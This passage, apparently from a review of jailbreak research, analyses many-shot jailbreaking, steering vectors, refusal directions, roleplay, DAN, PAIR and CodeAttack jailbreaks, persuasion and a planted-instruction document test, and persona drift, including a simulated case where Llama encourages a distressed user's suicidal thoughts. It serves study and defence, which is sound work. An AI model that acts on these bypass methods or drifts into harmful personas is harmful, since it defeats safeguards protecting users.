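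Researchers had already tried this kind of attack with a few examples. The long version became possible during 2023, when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Products that people use for everyday work now have long windows, and they improve performance. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, Opus 4.8 scores higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000 throughout a 12-hour run. Shortening the window would stop the attack, but it would also make the model less useful.

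### A smooth law behind the jump

Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful response, which shows progress even when the response is too rare to turn up in samples. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

−log P = C·n^(−α) + K

Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets how unlikely the response is to begin with, *α* sets how quickly examples help, and *K* is a floor. The quantity −log P is 0 when the response is certain and grows as the response becomes less likely. With the invented values C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one response would behave like this:

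| Examples | −log P | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves −log P. But the share of answers that are harmful rises from almost none with 4 examples to more than a third with 64. At least part of the suddenness comes from converting a steady change in −log P into a probability.

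The same kind of law described how models learn harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changes to its weights. If it does, it may be difficult to prevent the attack without damaging that ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, so they needed fewer to reach a given probability of a harmful response.

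Ordinary safety training and extra training on harmless replies to attacks of up to ten examples both raised *C* but left *α* roughly unchanged. In the table, doubling *C* to 16 means an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, so this training delays the attack without stopping it.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some of which were attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. The training substantially flattened the curve and nearly eliminated successful attacks at 48 examples. Their training attacks contained up to 65 examples instead of ten, which may explain the difference. Their context window was only 8,192 tokens, so they could not test hundreds of examples. For one dataset, they projected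 that the attack would begin to work again at about 256 examples.

### Belief as log-odds

The power law describes the curve but doesn't explain why examples and steering vectors should have related effects. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025, revised in March 2026), offers an explanation based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. In this account, a model has a "belief" that it should act out a certain persona, meaning only a probability that researchers can infer from its answers. Each example is evidence for that persona, while a steering vector shifts the belief directly.

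The account is easiest to state in log-odds. If a behaviour has probability *p*, its odds are o = p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2, and 0.1 gives −2.2. To convert back, one uses the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(log o) = 1/(1 + e^(−log o))

Let *c* be the persona, *c'* everything else, and *x* the examples in the prompt. Bayes' theorem gives

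p(c|x)/p(c'|x) = [p(c)/p(c')] · [p(x|c)/p(x|c')]

The left side is the odds of the persona once the model has processed the examples. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is how much more probable the examples are under the persona than under the alternative. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log o = log[p(c)/p(c')] + log[p(x|c)/p(x|c')]

The first term does not depend on the examples, so it is a constant, *b*. A model with *b* = −6 starts with odds of about 400 to 1 against the persona.

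The second term grows with the number of examples, *N*. If every example matches the persona and each one counts equally against the alternative, the term is proportional to *N*. Real models get less out of each further example, however, so Bigelow and colleagues bring in the power law as an assumption. Suppose the *n*th example adds evidence A/n^α, with *α* between 0 and 1. Replacing the sum over all *N* examples with an integral gives

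A·N^(1−α)/(1 − α) = γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α)

Steering needs a further assumption, that one direction in the activations represents the belief, so that a simple probe can read the log-odds as w·h plus a constant. Adding m·v to the activation *h* then changes the reading to

w·(h + m·v) + constant = w·h + m·(w·v) + constant

The number w·v is the same for every prompt. Call it *a*, and steering adds a·m. In the earlier two-number example, steering with m = 1 raised a probe's score from 8 to 18, and it would add the same 10 to the score of any other token. Putting the three parts together gives the belief equation:

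log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

One equation in the paper puts a minus sign in front of the log-odds inside σ. With the definition of σ above, this would make the behaviour less likely as examples accumulated. A derivation in the appendix resolves the conflict by defining σ with the opposite sign convention. With the definition above, the correct form is p = σ(log o).

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as changing the model's prior belief and examples as supplying evidence. In the equation, though, a push of a·m has the same effect on *p* whether one counts it as a change to the prior or as a fixed amount of extra evidence.

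### When the balance tips

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass 0. Setting the equation to 0 and solving for *N* gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For an example with invented values, take a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The equation becomes log o = 2m − 6 + √N, and the crossover is at (6 − 2m)² examples. That is 36 without steering, 16 when m = 1 and 64 when m = −1. The probabilities are:

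| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 49 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Without steering, the first four examples raise the log-odds by 2 but the probability by less than 0.02. Going from 25 examples to 49 also raises the log-odds by 2, but the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. The middle of the curve is steep because σ is steep there, even though each example adds less evidence than the one before.

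Averaged over many samples, the change between 16 and 64 examples is fairly gradual. It looks sudden in the many applications that make the model give its most probable answer every time. On a yes-or-no question, such a model would switch from the ordinary answer with 35 examples to the persona's answer with 37.

### How well the equation predicts

The main experiments used five sets of 1,000 questions, one for each persona. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question gives a statement and asks the model whether it would say such a thing. "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model cannot match the persona by always giving the same answer.

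Bigelow and colleagues made difference-in-means vectors and added them at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random prompts. For each persona, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* to the remaining averages, and predicted the averages they had left out. They repeated this until they had left out every strength once, then did the same with two other models.

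| Model | Correlation with held-out results | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The larger Llama-3.1-70B also gave a correlation of 0.98, though it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.87 for traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science, and 0.96 on a task without personas, in which Llama had to learn from examples that the labels for good, neutral and bad financial news had changed places.

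These are good results for an equation with four constants, but the 0.98 slightly overstates how well it predicts. Many of the averages lie on a long plateau near 1, which almost any S-shaped curve would fit. Most of the held-out strengths also lay between strengths the researchers had used for fitting. The crossover points are a harder test, because they lie on the steep part of the curve. Even there, the researchers fitted the constants separately for each persona and model, so some of a model's behaviour has to be measured before the equation can predict the rest.

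A close fit also doesn't show that the model performs Bayesian updating. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a related formula on seven instruction-tuned models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian theory behind it. The Bayesian formula did better in experiments on small models trained on artificial data, where it predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5 percent with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues conclude only that the behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning.

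The belief equation and the power law cannot both be exact. In the invented example, going from 100 examples to 400 would reduce −log p from 0.018 to less than 0.000001, whereas a power law with α = 0.5 and no floor would only halve it. With noisy data and at most a few hundred examples, both curves can fit well enough, so a good fit is stronger evidence of the general shape of the change than of its cause.

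### What a fixed opposing vector could do

The equation suggests that adding a fixed vector against the unwanted behaviour would increase the number of examples needed to reach the crossover, but wouldn't prevent it. The vector makes *m* negative, but the term a·m stays the same however long the prompt is, while γN^(1−α) keeps growing. This is an inference from the formula, since Bigelow and colleagues did not set out to test defences.

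Moving the crossover far enough might still be useful, because context windows are limited. In the invented example, m = −3 moves the crossover from 36 examples to 144. But if each exchange took 100 tokens, a million-token window would hold 10,000 of them, and the defender would need m = −47 to keep the crossover beyond the window. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiments, steering followed the equation only for multipliers between about −3 and 3 on three personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of either answer drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. For a defender, that would be worse than no steering if the unwanted answer was rare to begin with.

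A fixed vector has the same effect in the equation as training that lowers *b*. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that tuning made harmful behaviour less probable at the start, but enough examples still brought it back. This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found for ordinary safety training. To remove the crossover, a defence would have to reduce how much the model learns from each example, as Ackerman and Panickssery's training seems to have done up to 48 examples, or steer more strongly as the examples accumulate. Experiments are needed to show whether steering can stop attacks in practice.

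Plain-text warnings also worked surprisingly well as a defence. Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after an attack containing 205 examples, and its success rate fell from 61 percent to 2 percent. Adding examples of refusals to the start of the prompt instead reduced it only to 54 percent. The equation could explain the second result, since a few examples of refusal are weak evidence against 205 examples of compliance. It doesn't obviously explain why a short warning worked so much better. The researchers left open how much such warnings would reduce the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

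Most prompt injections contain a single command instead of a long series of examples, so *N* has no natural value for them. The equation therefore applies more directly to many-shot attacks than to an instruction hidden in a web page.

### Counting examples is not enough

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, a separate group, tested the belief equation in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They filled prompts with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers that never named him. As they added facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler more often. The increase followed an S-shaped curve that the equation fitted well, with the crossover at about six facts. The model's answers to unrelated ethical and everyday questions also became worse, although none of the facts concerned ethics or politics.

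The same procedure failed with lists about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples need to point to a persona that the model learned well in training. If so, *γ* in the equation would be close to zero for some sets of examples, and the theory does not predict which ones.

They also mixed the Hitler facts with an equal number of answers from an ordinary AI assistant, and put start and end tags around the Hitler facts only. When the final question had the tags, the model answered as Hitler almost every time. Without them, its answers stayed closer to the ordinary assistant's. A single total of the evidence in the prompt cannot explain this, because it was the same in both cases. The model seems to have counted tagged and untagged text separately, which would need at least two versions of the equation.

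Newer models can also change after very few examples. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area, then asked harmless questions about something else. With 16 examples, 1 to 24 percent of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the area, and two examples could be enough to produce the effect. Larger models were typically more susceptible. But more examples do not always help. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested up to 16 examples and found that the first few brought most of the gain for broad behaviours, while further examples could make the result worse for narrowly specified ones.

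The results hardest to reconcile with the theory are in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), who tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The attack success rate often rose early, fell as they added more examples, and rose again near the maximum length. For prompts of the same length, using 128, 512 or 2,048 examples made little difference. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Even meaningless text could make an attack succeed.

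If examples act as evidence, harmless answers should strengthen the ordinary assistant persona and weaken the attack. But these prompts also began with a malicious instruction about a secret role. When a safe instruction replaced it, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. One explanation is that the malicious instruction made the model more likely to adopt the secret role, while the long filler weakened its safety behaviour. Kim and colleagues also found that harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones on Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, as the evidence account predicts. Prompt length itself is probably a second cause of success in very long attacks, and the belief equation does not include it.

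### Adding to belief is not adding a vector

The equation adds the effect of examples on the answer to the effect of steering. It doesn't specify how either effect arises, so it doesn't show that examples work by adding a steering vector.

Suppose a model has two numbers per token, (x, y), and its final layer computes the log-odds as 2x + y − 6. The activation starts at (0, 0), steering adds (m, 0), and *N* examples add (0, √N). The log-odds are then 2m + √N − 6, as in the worked example, even though the two changes are perpendicular. Steering alone with m = 3 moves the activation to (3, 0), and 36 examples alone move it to (0, 6). Both give a probability of 0.5, but the two activations are about 6.7 apart, more than the distance of 3 that steering moved the activation.

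The belief equation is therefore compatible with the growing distance that Mishra and colleagues measured between steered activations and the activations from prompts full of harmful examples. The examples might also work without adding a fixed vector, for instance by changing what later tokens attend to.

One of Bigelow and colleagues' experiments suggests that the persona's direction changes as examples are added. They computed steering vectors from questions preceded by varying numbers of examples. Their similarity to the ordinary steering vector dropped suddenly with the first example. When all the vectors were scaled to the same length, those computed after examples steered more weakly than the ordinary one, which the researchers found counter-intuitive and could not explain. The derivation assumes that the persona's direction is the same at every value of *N*, so the equation may not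 account for changes in how the model represents the persona.

The assumption about steering is also fragile in other ways. Steering worked at only one or a few layers in each model, except on phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, where it had no clear effect. High probe accuracy at a layer does not mean that steering will work there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a probe that was more than 93 percent accurate at all 26 layers, although steering at the early layers had no effect.

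The test results are also averages, mostly over yes-or-no questions about personas and mostly from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In the equation, a vector adds the same amount to the log-odds for every prompt. But when researchers measured individual prompts, steering vectors moved large minorities of them the wrong way, and an average can follow a smooth curve even when many individual prompts do not. Finding out whether examples move a model along the same direction as a steering vector requires measuring the activations themselves as the prompt grows.

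## What do jailbreaks and persuasive conversations do to activations?

Much of the research on what jailbreaks do inside a model starts from the refusal direction, a steering vector that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They ran harmful and harmless instructions through chat models and recorded activations at a chat-template token between the instruction and the assistant's reply. They then subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave a difference-in-means vector. Adding this vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones.

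Removing a direction is different from subtracting a fixed vector. If *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, removal replaces each activation *h* with

h' = h − (h·r)r

If r = (0.6, 0.8), a token with activation h = (5, 5) has h·r = 7, so it loses 7r = (4.2, 5.6) and ends at (0.8, −0.6). A token at (4, −3) has h·r = 0 and does not move. Each token loses its entire component along r, whereas constant steering would subtract the same multiple of r from both.

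Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of near-gibberish that an algorithm tunes until the model complies, suppress this direction. So at least one kind of text attack has a similar effect to the edit. Other attacks might get the model to comply in a different way, for example by making it treat the request as harmless.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated these possibilities by measuring a few tokens earlier, at the last token of the instruction. The same subtraction gave a different vector there, which seemed to track whether the model recognised the request as harmful. The refusal direction came from the template tokens that follow the instruction.

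Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured how far the two directions agree at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their cosine similarity peaked around layer 12 and fell sharply in the late layers, where a prompt can therefore activate one without the other. They then tested three jailbreaks that had succeeded, and at layer 27 each left a different pattern:

| Attack | Method | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
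|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona with no rules | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewords the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The PAIR result is hard to explain simply because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. Yet Chua and colleagues say elsewhere, in summarising their findings, that successful attacks suppress refusal. A defender would have missed PAIR by monitoring only the refusal direction, or DAN by monitoring only the harm direction.

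Chua and colleagues also measured both directions over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Both were strongly active for DAN and PAIR, much as they are for other harmful text, but less active for CodeAttack. The model apparently detects the harm once it is writing the answer, which is usually too late for it to refuse. The team used this finding to design a training method that rewards the model for activating the two directions together, in both the prompt and the reply. It cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The training also taught the model explicit refusals, which could account for some of the gain.

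The harmful and harmless prompts in these measurements came from different datasets, so the directions may include differences in topic and style. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) avoided much of this problem by writing a benign request to match each harmful one in topic and grammatical form. They placed both in four roleplay settings, such as a military briefing or a red-team exercise. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests ranged from 41 to 99 percent without the roleplay and from 0 to 10 percent with it.

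For each pair, they subtracted the benign activation from the harmful one and averaged the results. Call this contrast *r* without the roleplay and *δ* with it. The share of the original contrast that survives is

ρ = (δ·r) / ‖r‖²

If r = (4, 0) and δ = (3, 1), then ρ = 12/16 = 0.75. A ρ of 1 means the roleplay preserved the contrast along its original direction, and 0 means it removed the contrast along that direction. In the late layers of three models, when roleplay had turned a refusal into an answer, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the tokens of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that begin the reply. The activations therefore still separated the harmful request from its benign partner at the request tokens, but little of that separation remained where the reply begins.

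When the model kept refusing despite the roleplay, ρ at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the contrast had still gone, so the amount left explains only part of why a model refuses. The comparison also has a confound, because prompts without roleplay began with a standard system message and prompts with roleplay did not. The exception was Gemma, whose template has no system role. Gemma showed the same pattern, so the missing message is unlikely to explain all of it.

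Chowdhury and colleagues changed how often models refused by editing activations at the start of the reply. Adding back the lost contrast restored refusal in every case at the best settings, but they tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the contrast. They also tried subtracting the average effect of the roleplay's fictional scenario, this time testing on held-out requests. Harmful compliance fell by 54.5 percentage points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but refusals of the paired benign requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit therefore made the models more likely to refuse in general, not just when requests were harmful.

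The roleplay's scenario and closing instructions also each raised harmful compliance more when the other was present. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the instructions raised compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the instructions to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7. This could happen even if every part added a fixed amount to the log-odds of complying, because the same addition changes a probability most when it is near 50%.

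### Drift as harmful examples accumulate

Many-shot jailbreaking allows a finer measurement than roleplay, which changes a prompt all at once, because researchers can keep the final request fixed while gradually adding examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They first found the two axes along which activations varied most across ordinary harmful and benign prompts. These axes mainly separated the harmful prompts from the benign ones. They then plotted the activation at the last token of one harmful query after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples of compliance.

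With one example, the query lay among the harmful prompts, and both models refused it. In both models, the query moved progressively closer to the benign side with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and lay entirely on that side with 16. Chen and colleagues interpret this as vector addition, with each example moving the query a little further in the same direction.

The drift shows that examples move a query's activations along a direction related to safety, which an attack's success rate cannot show. It is less clear which direction this is, because a plot fitted to harmful and benign prompts at their last token mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. The plot also has only two dimensions, and examples may also change the activations a lot in other dimensions, so the drift is compatible with the growing distance from steered activations that Mishra and colleagues measured.

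The proposed explanation has a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues treat the examples as a temporary round of fine-tuning, building on the idea of context as an implicit weight update. Let *gᵢ* be the change that one training step on example *i* would make to the query's activation, and *η* the size of the step. In simplified form, their formula for the shift caused by *N* examples is

shift ≈ (η/N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

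Dividing by *N* turns the sum into an average. If every example pushes by about the same vector *g*, one example gives a shift of ηg, and 16 examples give (η/16)·16g, which is also ηg. With varied examples, a larger *N* would bring the shift closer to the typical push but wouldn't make it longer. As written, the formula doesn't predict the steady drift it is meant to explain.

Dropping the 1/N would fix this, and their equation for ordinary fine-tuning is a sum. The shift would then grow in proportion to *N*, so going from 8 examples to 16 would move the query eight times as far as going from 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues report the order of the points but not the distances between them, so their results do not test this prediction. The derivation also assumes that the total step is small, which becomes less accurate with each example added to a sum. The drift is better evidence that examples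 have a cumulative effect than that they work like fine-tuning.

### A refusal placed after the question

Chen and colleagues use the same theory to justify a defence called SafeEnd. After the attacker's final question, the defender adds one fixed example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. According to the theory, this example pushes the harmful query's activation back to where the model would refuse it.

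An example added after the harmful query cannot change the query's activations, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The example can affect only the tokens that come after it, including the reply. Chen and colleagues also suggest that one refusal outweighs many harmful examples because it produces a much larger gradient, but they do not measure the gradients.

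Whatever the reason, the defence worked very well in their tests. These are the attack success rates, in percent, on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Crescendo is an attack that escalates gradually over several turns:

| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Crescendo, no defence | Crescendo, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 48.8 | 0.0 |
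| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |

Chen and colleagues label these as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere they report that Llama's rate peaked at 63.5 percent with 64 examples and that Qwen's kept rising up to 256 examples, reaching 39.5 percent. It is therefore unclear how many examples were in the prompts behind the many-shot columns. SafeEnd kept the rate at or below about 4 percent on both models between 32 and 256 examples.

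Adding another exchange after the question barely changed Llama's results on ordinary tasks, which is evidence against the idea that the model loses track of the question. Its score on school mathematics problems went from 78.1 to 77.8, and its rate of refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous went from 9.0 to 9.2 percent.

The example's position mattered a lot. The many-shot attack on Llama still succeeded 58.0 percent of the time with the same example at the start of the prompt, and 42.5 percent with it in the middle. This helps explain why Anil and colleagues found that refusals at the start of a prompt did little, while warnings on both sides of the attack worked well. The text nearest the reply probably has an outsized influence on it. The exact zeros for Crescendo recur for another multi-turn attack on all four models, and results that clean warrant independent replication. The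 attackers also did not know about the added example, and one who did could tell the model in advance to ignore it.

### What the examples teach

An example of an assistant complying with a harmful request can teach a model at least two things: to do as it is told, and to answer harmful requests. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing harmful examples with benign ones, in which the assistant helps with an ordinary request. They used up to 128 examples and tested the models on 1,404 harmful questions. Replacing harmful examples with benign ones made a difference in all four models, which it would not have done if they had learned only a general habit of complying. However, GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to examples of either kind.

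To find out what the benign examples contributed, they fitted the log-odds of complying to

log-odds = β₀ + β₁·log(N_h + 1) + β₂·log(N_b + 1)

where *N_h* and *N_b* are the numbers of harmful and benign examples. A positive β₂ means that benign examples help the attack, and a negative one that they weaken it. With natural logarithms, 31 benign examples would multiply the odds of complying as follows:

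| Model | β₂ | Effect of 31 benign examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after its first stage of training on example answers | +0.092 | × 1.38 |

The last row comes from an earlier checkpoint of the OLMo model, where benign examples did teach a general habit of complying. The effect disappeared after the next stage, preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This is only one model family, but it suggests that whether benign examples help an attacker depends on how the developer trained the model.

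Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant in Llama and Gemma. The benign examples may instead take up attention that would otherwise have gone to the harmful ones. These experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether benign examples push activations away from compliance or only weaken the push toward it. Still, the results make it harder to argue that every example moves activations further along a single compliance direction.

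With 32 examples of each kind, an attack worked best when the harmful ones came last. Putting them first lowered the compliance rate by about 35 points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo, and putting them in the middle lowered it about as much. A sum of fixed vectors is the same in any order, so if examples do add vectors, the size of each vector must depend on the example's position.

The examples also affect refusals differently in Llama and Gemma. When every example answer began with "Answer:", Llama copied the word in 86.9 percent of its refusals, while Gemma's refusals almost never copied the examples' format. This suggests that the examples influence the form of Llama's replies separately from its decision to comply, while a refusal in Gemma overrides both influences.

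### Do different jailbreaks share a direction?

If each kind of jailbreak moved activations in its own way, a defender would need a separate vector for each, but encouraging evidence from 2024 suggested that one might be enough. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) took 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, and kept the types that worked on each of four chat models. Their jailbreak vector for each type is an average prompt effect, which they calculated by subtracting the activation of the plain request from that of the same request inside the jailbreak, at the last token of the instruction, and averaging over requests.

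They subtracted these vectors, one at a time, at every token while the models processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. Most vectors brought the average success rate across all jailbreak types below 5 percent, and the least effective one left it at about 14 percent. The vector from adversarial suffixes stopped every tested attack on the three models where they used it, even though most of the other attacks were in readable English. A random vector of the same length left 57 to 71 percent of the attacks working, so noise alone accounts for some of the reduction, but far from all of it.

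Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the reverse effect. The models complied with 27 to 93 percent of these requests, depending on the vector and model, compared with 0 to 19 percent for a random vector.

This transfer is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Every jailbreak vector points from the activations for a request the model would usually refuse to those for a version it usually answers. Each vector therefore probably includes some movement away from refusal, however the jailbreak works, and subtracting any of them would make the model more likely to refuse. The vectors for different jailbreaks mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.5, one vector accounts for only a quarter of the other's squared length, so the two could still differ substantially. The transfer tests also covered only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the same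 subtraction would block ordinary ones, which was the problem in the roleplay experiments.

Ball and colleagues suspected that different jailbreaks work by weakening the model's perception of harm. Most successful jailbreaks did reduce the activations' similarity to a harmfulness vector. But the jailbreaks that reduced it most were not the most successful, and one persona attack worked 97 percent of the time on Qwen with a relatively small reduction. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The three patterns that Chua and colleagues later found could explain why the relationship was so loose, since DAN succeeds while the harm direction is still active.

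Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) have since found several refusal directions that act independently of one another, which calls into question whether refusal has only one. Current evidence therefore suggests that different attacks all reduce refusal, but in different ways. Adding a refusal vector can block many of them because it increases refusal directly, however the attack reduced it, but it doesn't distinguish requests that should be refused from those that shouldn't.

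### How a persuasive passage changes an answer

Unlike a jailbreak, persuasion may lead a model to an answer it has no rule against. The model gets a fact wrong that it would otherwise have got right. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced this step by step in four model families, using four-option multiple-choice questions. It presented each question once with a neutral sentence and once with a passage arguing for a wrong answer, then studied cases where the passage changed the model's answer.

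They first copied the output of one component at a time from the neutral run into the persuasive run, to see which copies restored the right answer. Nearly all the components had almost no effect. A few attention heads in the middle layers had a large effect, and a single head in layer 17 of Llama-3 had the largest. That head's output fell into four clusters, one for each answer option. When persuasion succeeded, the output jumped from the cluster for the right answer to the cluster for the answer promoted in the passage.

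Next, they copied only this head's attention pattern and left the content it read unchanged. This raised the probability of the right answer by 42 points on average, compared with 47 for copying the head's whole output. The head therefore attends to one option and copies it, with little weighing of evidence, and persuasion mainly changes which option it copies. A single direction in the options' activations largely controls that choice. When the researchers increased an option's value along this direction in the activations the head reads, the model chose that option more often. Heads in earlier layers set this value by reading key words in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer.

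This resembles steering in that a push along one direction changes the answer. But the push acts on the tokens of particular options and works by redirecting attention. Steering with a refusal vector, by contrast, lost little of its effect when researchers froze attention.

The sudden jump may also be partly due to the task. A head that copies one of four letters has only four options, so it could not show a model becoming gradually less sure in a free conversation. Sun and colleagues make no claim about open-ended answers.

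Another version of the experiment was close to a prompt injection. The model had to pick the best of four web documents, one of which contained an added instruction urging the model to choose it. The same few heads accounted for most of the effect. A small correction to how those heads read their input made the model choose the planted document 29 to 47 percentage points less often. It also changed 18 to 32 percent of the model's choices when there was no planted instruction, which would be a serious drawback in a search product.

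The evidence is weaker for persuasion that takes several turns. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used probes to find where in a conversation someone was persuaded. This happened in the last one or two turns of artificial conversations and around the middle of human ones. The evidence is only correlational, since a probe can locate a change of mind without showing what caused it.

### Personas and conversation history

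A long conversation can also change which character a model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They used system prompts to put each model into 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, asked the same 240 questions in every role, and averaged the activations over the answers. They then subtracted the average activations across roles from those of the model's ordinary behaviour, and called the resulting vector the Assistant Axis.

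Steering models away from the assistant end of this axis made them more likely to claim to be human or invent a new name for themselves. Steering towards it made persona-based jailbreaks less successful. The main directions that separate roles accounted for 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations during ordinary chat replies, so persona is only part of what activations contain.

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks. They drifted away from it, even without a jailbreak attempt, when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

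To limit the drift, they set a minimum value *τ* along the axis:

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

With *v* of length 1 and τ = 5, a token at 3 along the axis moves up to 5, and a token at 7 stays at 7. Unlike constant steering, this changes only the tokens that have drifted below τ. At the best settings, the method reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent on Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four tests of ability.

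Earlier turns can hold a model in its new state only as long as later tokens attend to them. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the previous one. They conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before.

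That goes against the idea that a model gets stuck, but the analysis can't rule it out. A message about grief usually comes from a conversation that has been about grief from the start, so the latest message also reflects the earlier ones. A cleaner test would put the same message after different conversation histories.

### When a direction changes its meaning

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to that test by asking Gemma 3 27B the same questions with and without a conversation before them. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts to tell true answers from false ones. For each question, they gave the model both answers in turn and calculated a margin, which is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. If the true answer scores 3 and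 the false one −2, the margin is 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the margin is −3, meaning the probe now rates the false answer as truer.

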